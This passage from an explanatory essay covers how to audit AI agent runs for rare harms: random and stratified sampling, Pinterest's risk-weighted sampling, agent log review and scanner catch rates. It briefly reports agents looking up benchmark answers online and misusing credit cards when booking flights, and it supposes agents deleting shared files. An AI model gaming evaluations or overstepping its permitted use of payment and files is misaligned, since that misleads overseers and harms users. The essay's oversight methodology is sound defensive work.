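The same bound applies to missed successes. In the earlier example, a team that read 95 of the 9,526 unflagged outputs would usually find no good ones. Under the rule, the unflagged outputs could still include about 300 good ones, in which case the scorer would have caught only 38% of all the good outputs.

The last row shows why people say random audits take too much reading to find rare harm. If harm occurs once in 20,000 runs, a team must read about 60,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding a case, which would take one person about eight years. If readers recognise only 80% of the harmful runs they open, the number rises to 75,000. A team sampling from a fixed archive can read somewhat less. Anthropic's July review had six affected runs among 141,006, so a random sample would have needed about 55,000 runs,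 or 39% of the archive, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Random audits are much more practical for common faults. If 0.5% of runs have a harmful side effect, 600 readings are enough.

### Reading more where harm is likelier

Stratified sampling divides the runs into groups, called strata, and samples some more heavily than others. Suppose an archive has 100,000 runs, of which 5,000 had internet access. Four of those 5,000 did harm, and so did one of the other 95,000, but the team doesn't know this. It can read only 3,000 runs.

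| How the team divides its readings | Chance of including a harmful run | Typical error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| At random across the whole archive | 14% | 13 runs |
| 2,500 with internet access, 500 without | 94% | 14 runs |
| 943 with internet access, 2,057 without | 58% | 8 runs |

The second plan is by far the best of the three for finding an incident. But it is slightly worse than plain random sampling for estimating how many there are, because each run in the 500 stands for 190 others, and one harmful run among them would raise the estimate by 190. The third plan follows a standard rule for estimating a total, which makes the number of readings in a group proportional to

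N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the size of the group and p is a guess at its harm rate. Even then, a typical error of 8 is larger than the true total of 5, so 3,000 readings cannot measure a harm this rare. Nor would 500 clean readings from the larger group prove it safe, since by the 3/n rule up to 0.6% of its runs, or 570, could be harmful.

Pinterest uses a smoother version, described by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Each item's chance of entering the daily sample is proportional to

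C × (s + ε)

where C is the number of views and s is a risk score from an existing model. The small constant ε gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. The analysts then weight each sampled item by the inverse of its chance, the same correction that medical researchers use for verification bias. For the same number of labels, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one that ignored the risk score.

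A bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but not biased. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the 95% interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate hardly changed. Relying too heavily on the score reduces precision more. Sampling by the fourth power of the score made the interval almost three times as wide as sampling by the score itself, because violations with low scores were rarely sampled and had very large weights when they were.

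### Reading agents' logs

AI researchers have begun to check logs as well as scores. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs. The team then inspected the logs with the help of a language model and found behavior that nobody had reported before, including some agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task and some misusing credit cards when booking flights. An accuracy score would not show either behavior, because an agent that finds the published answers can score as well as one that works them out, and a flight can be the right one even if the agent paid for it improperly.

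The team published all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run. Much of that is probably repetition, because an agent typically resends its earlier context to the model at each step. Even so, 15 minutes is an optimistic estimate for a person to read a long run.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends logging everything the agent received, did and submitted, along with what the grader was given, its marking criteria and its decision. An auditor with the grader's record can tell whether a failed run was bad work or good work wrongly marked. Autoresearch's one-line log entries would be too brief to show the difference.

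### Errors that leave no trace

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) uses a simulation to compare reviewing only the cases an AI system flags with also reviewing cases it did not flag. SNAP is the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states will pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors, counting both overpayments and underpayments, reach 6% of the total. In the data, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) started at or above that level.

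| What reviewers check before payment | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| Only the possible errors that AI flags | 19 |
| Cases in order of a statistical risk score, without AI | 25 |
| AI flags first, then unflagged cases in order of risk | 26 |

In Massachusetts, the error rate was still above 6% after reviewers had checked every flag. The simulated AI compares the documents in a file with what the caseworker entered, so it can catch a mistyped wage but not income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. Even when Chohlas-Wood assumed that it flagged every visible error, checking flags alone met the target in only 21 jurisdictions. But where both methods met the target, using the risk score alone typically took about seven times as much work as combining it with flags.

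Washington, D.C. just missed the target under the combined method, partly because reviewers checked only the flagged items in flagged cases. When they also searched other parts of those cases, all 27 jurisdictions got below 6%, usually at a higher cost. A flag for one error can therefore lead reviewers to miss another in the same file.

Chohlas-Wood used a hypothetical AI system, assuming that it would flag 80% of visible errors and that 80% of its flags would be correct. The figure in the first row of the table, 19, ranged from 14 to 27 depending on how many kinds of error the AI was assumed to detect. Reviewers took unflagged cases in order of risk, so the result supports reviewing unflagged cases, but not necessarily choosing them at random.

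But the simulation depended on random audits. Each month, state auditors draw a random sample of households, interview them again and collect new information. Without those interviews, Chohlas-Wood could not have known how many errors don't show up in the file. Neither a person nor a machine can find damage in an agent's log if the log doesn't record it, so the equivalent audit for an agent would be to check network records or the state of a shared disk.

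### Random reading or machine scanning

The obvious alternative to 60,000 human readings is to have a model scan every log. Suppose 50 of a million runs are harmful, and the scanner flags 90% of the harmful runs and 0.1% of the harmless ones. People then read about 1,045 logs and find 45 harmful runs, or one in every 23 logs. If they chose logs at random, they would read an average of 20,000 to find each harmful run. The cost objection is therefore correct if the aim is to find a rare harm that someone can already describe.

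Flagged runs alone aren't enough to estimate the scanner's catch rate. With five harmful runs left among roughly 999,000 unflagged ones, a team would have to read about 45% of the unflagged runs to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the team did a smaller audit of 3,000 runs and found nothing harmful, the scanner could still have missed up to 1,000 cases.

But the same 3,000 readings would very probably reveal a common problem that the scanner's designers had not thought of. If agents deleted shared files in 0.5% of runs, the sample would contain about 15 cases. The team must draw the sample from a complete list of runs, not from the scanner's own archive, because the archive may lack runs that nobody gave the scanner, as happened in Anthropic's first search.

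Simply counting the scanner's alarms doesn't measure a rare harm either. If a scanner catches a share r of harmful runs and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then the true harm rate is

(share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Dobi and colleagues recommend this correction when false alarms are too common to ignore, but it works only if f is known precisely. In the example with 50 harmful runs, the scanner flags 0.1045% of all logs. If the team believed f was 0.105% instead of 0.1%, the formula would give a harm rate below zero. People therefore have to read the flagged logs. Pinterest's machine labels more than a million items a day, and the company sends a random subsample to human reviewers to check the machine's error rates.

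Other ways to estimate what a scanner misses take less work. A team can plant known incidents among the logs, read more of the runs that scored just below the alarm threshold, or build a second scanner that works differently. If the second scanner finds 40 harmful runs and the first caught 36 of them, the first scanner's catch rate is about 90%. This assumes that the two scanners make unrelated mistakes. If both are language models, they may well miss the same runs, which would make the estimate too high.
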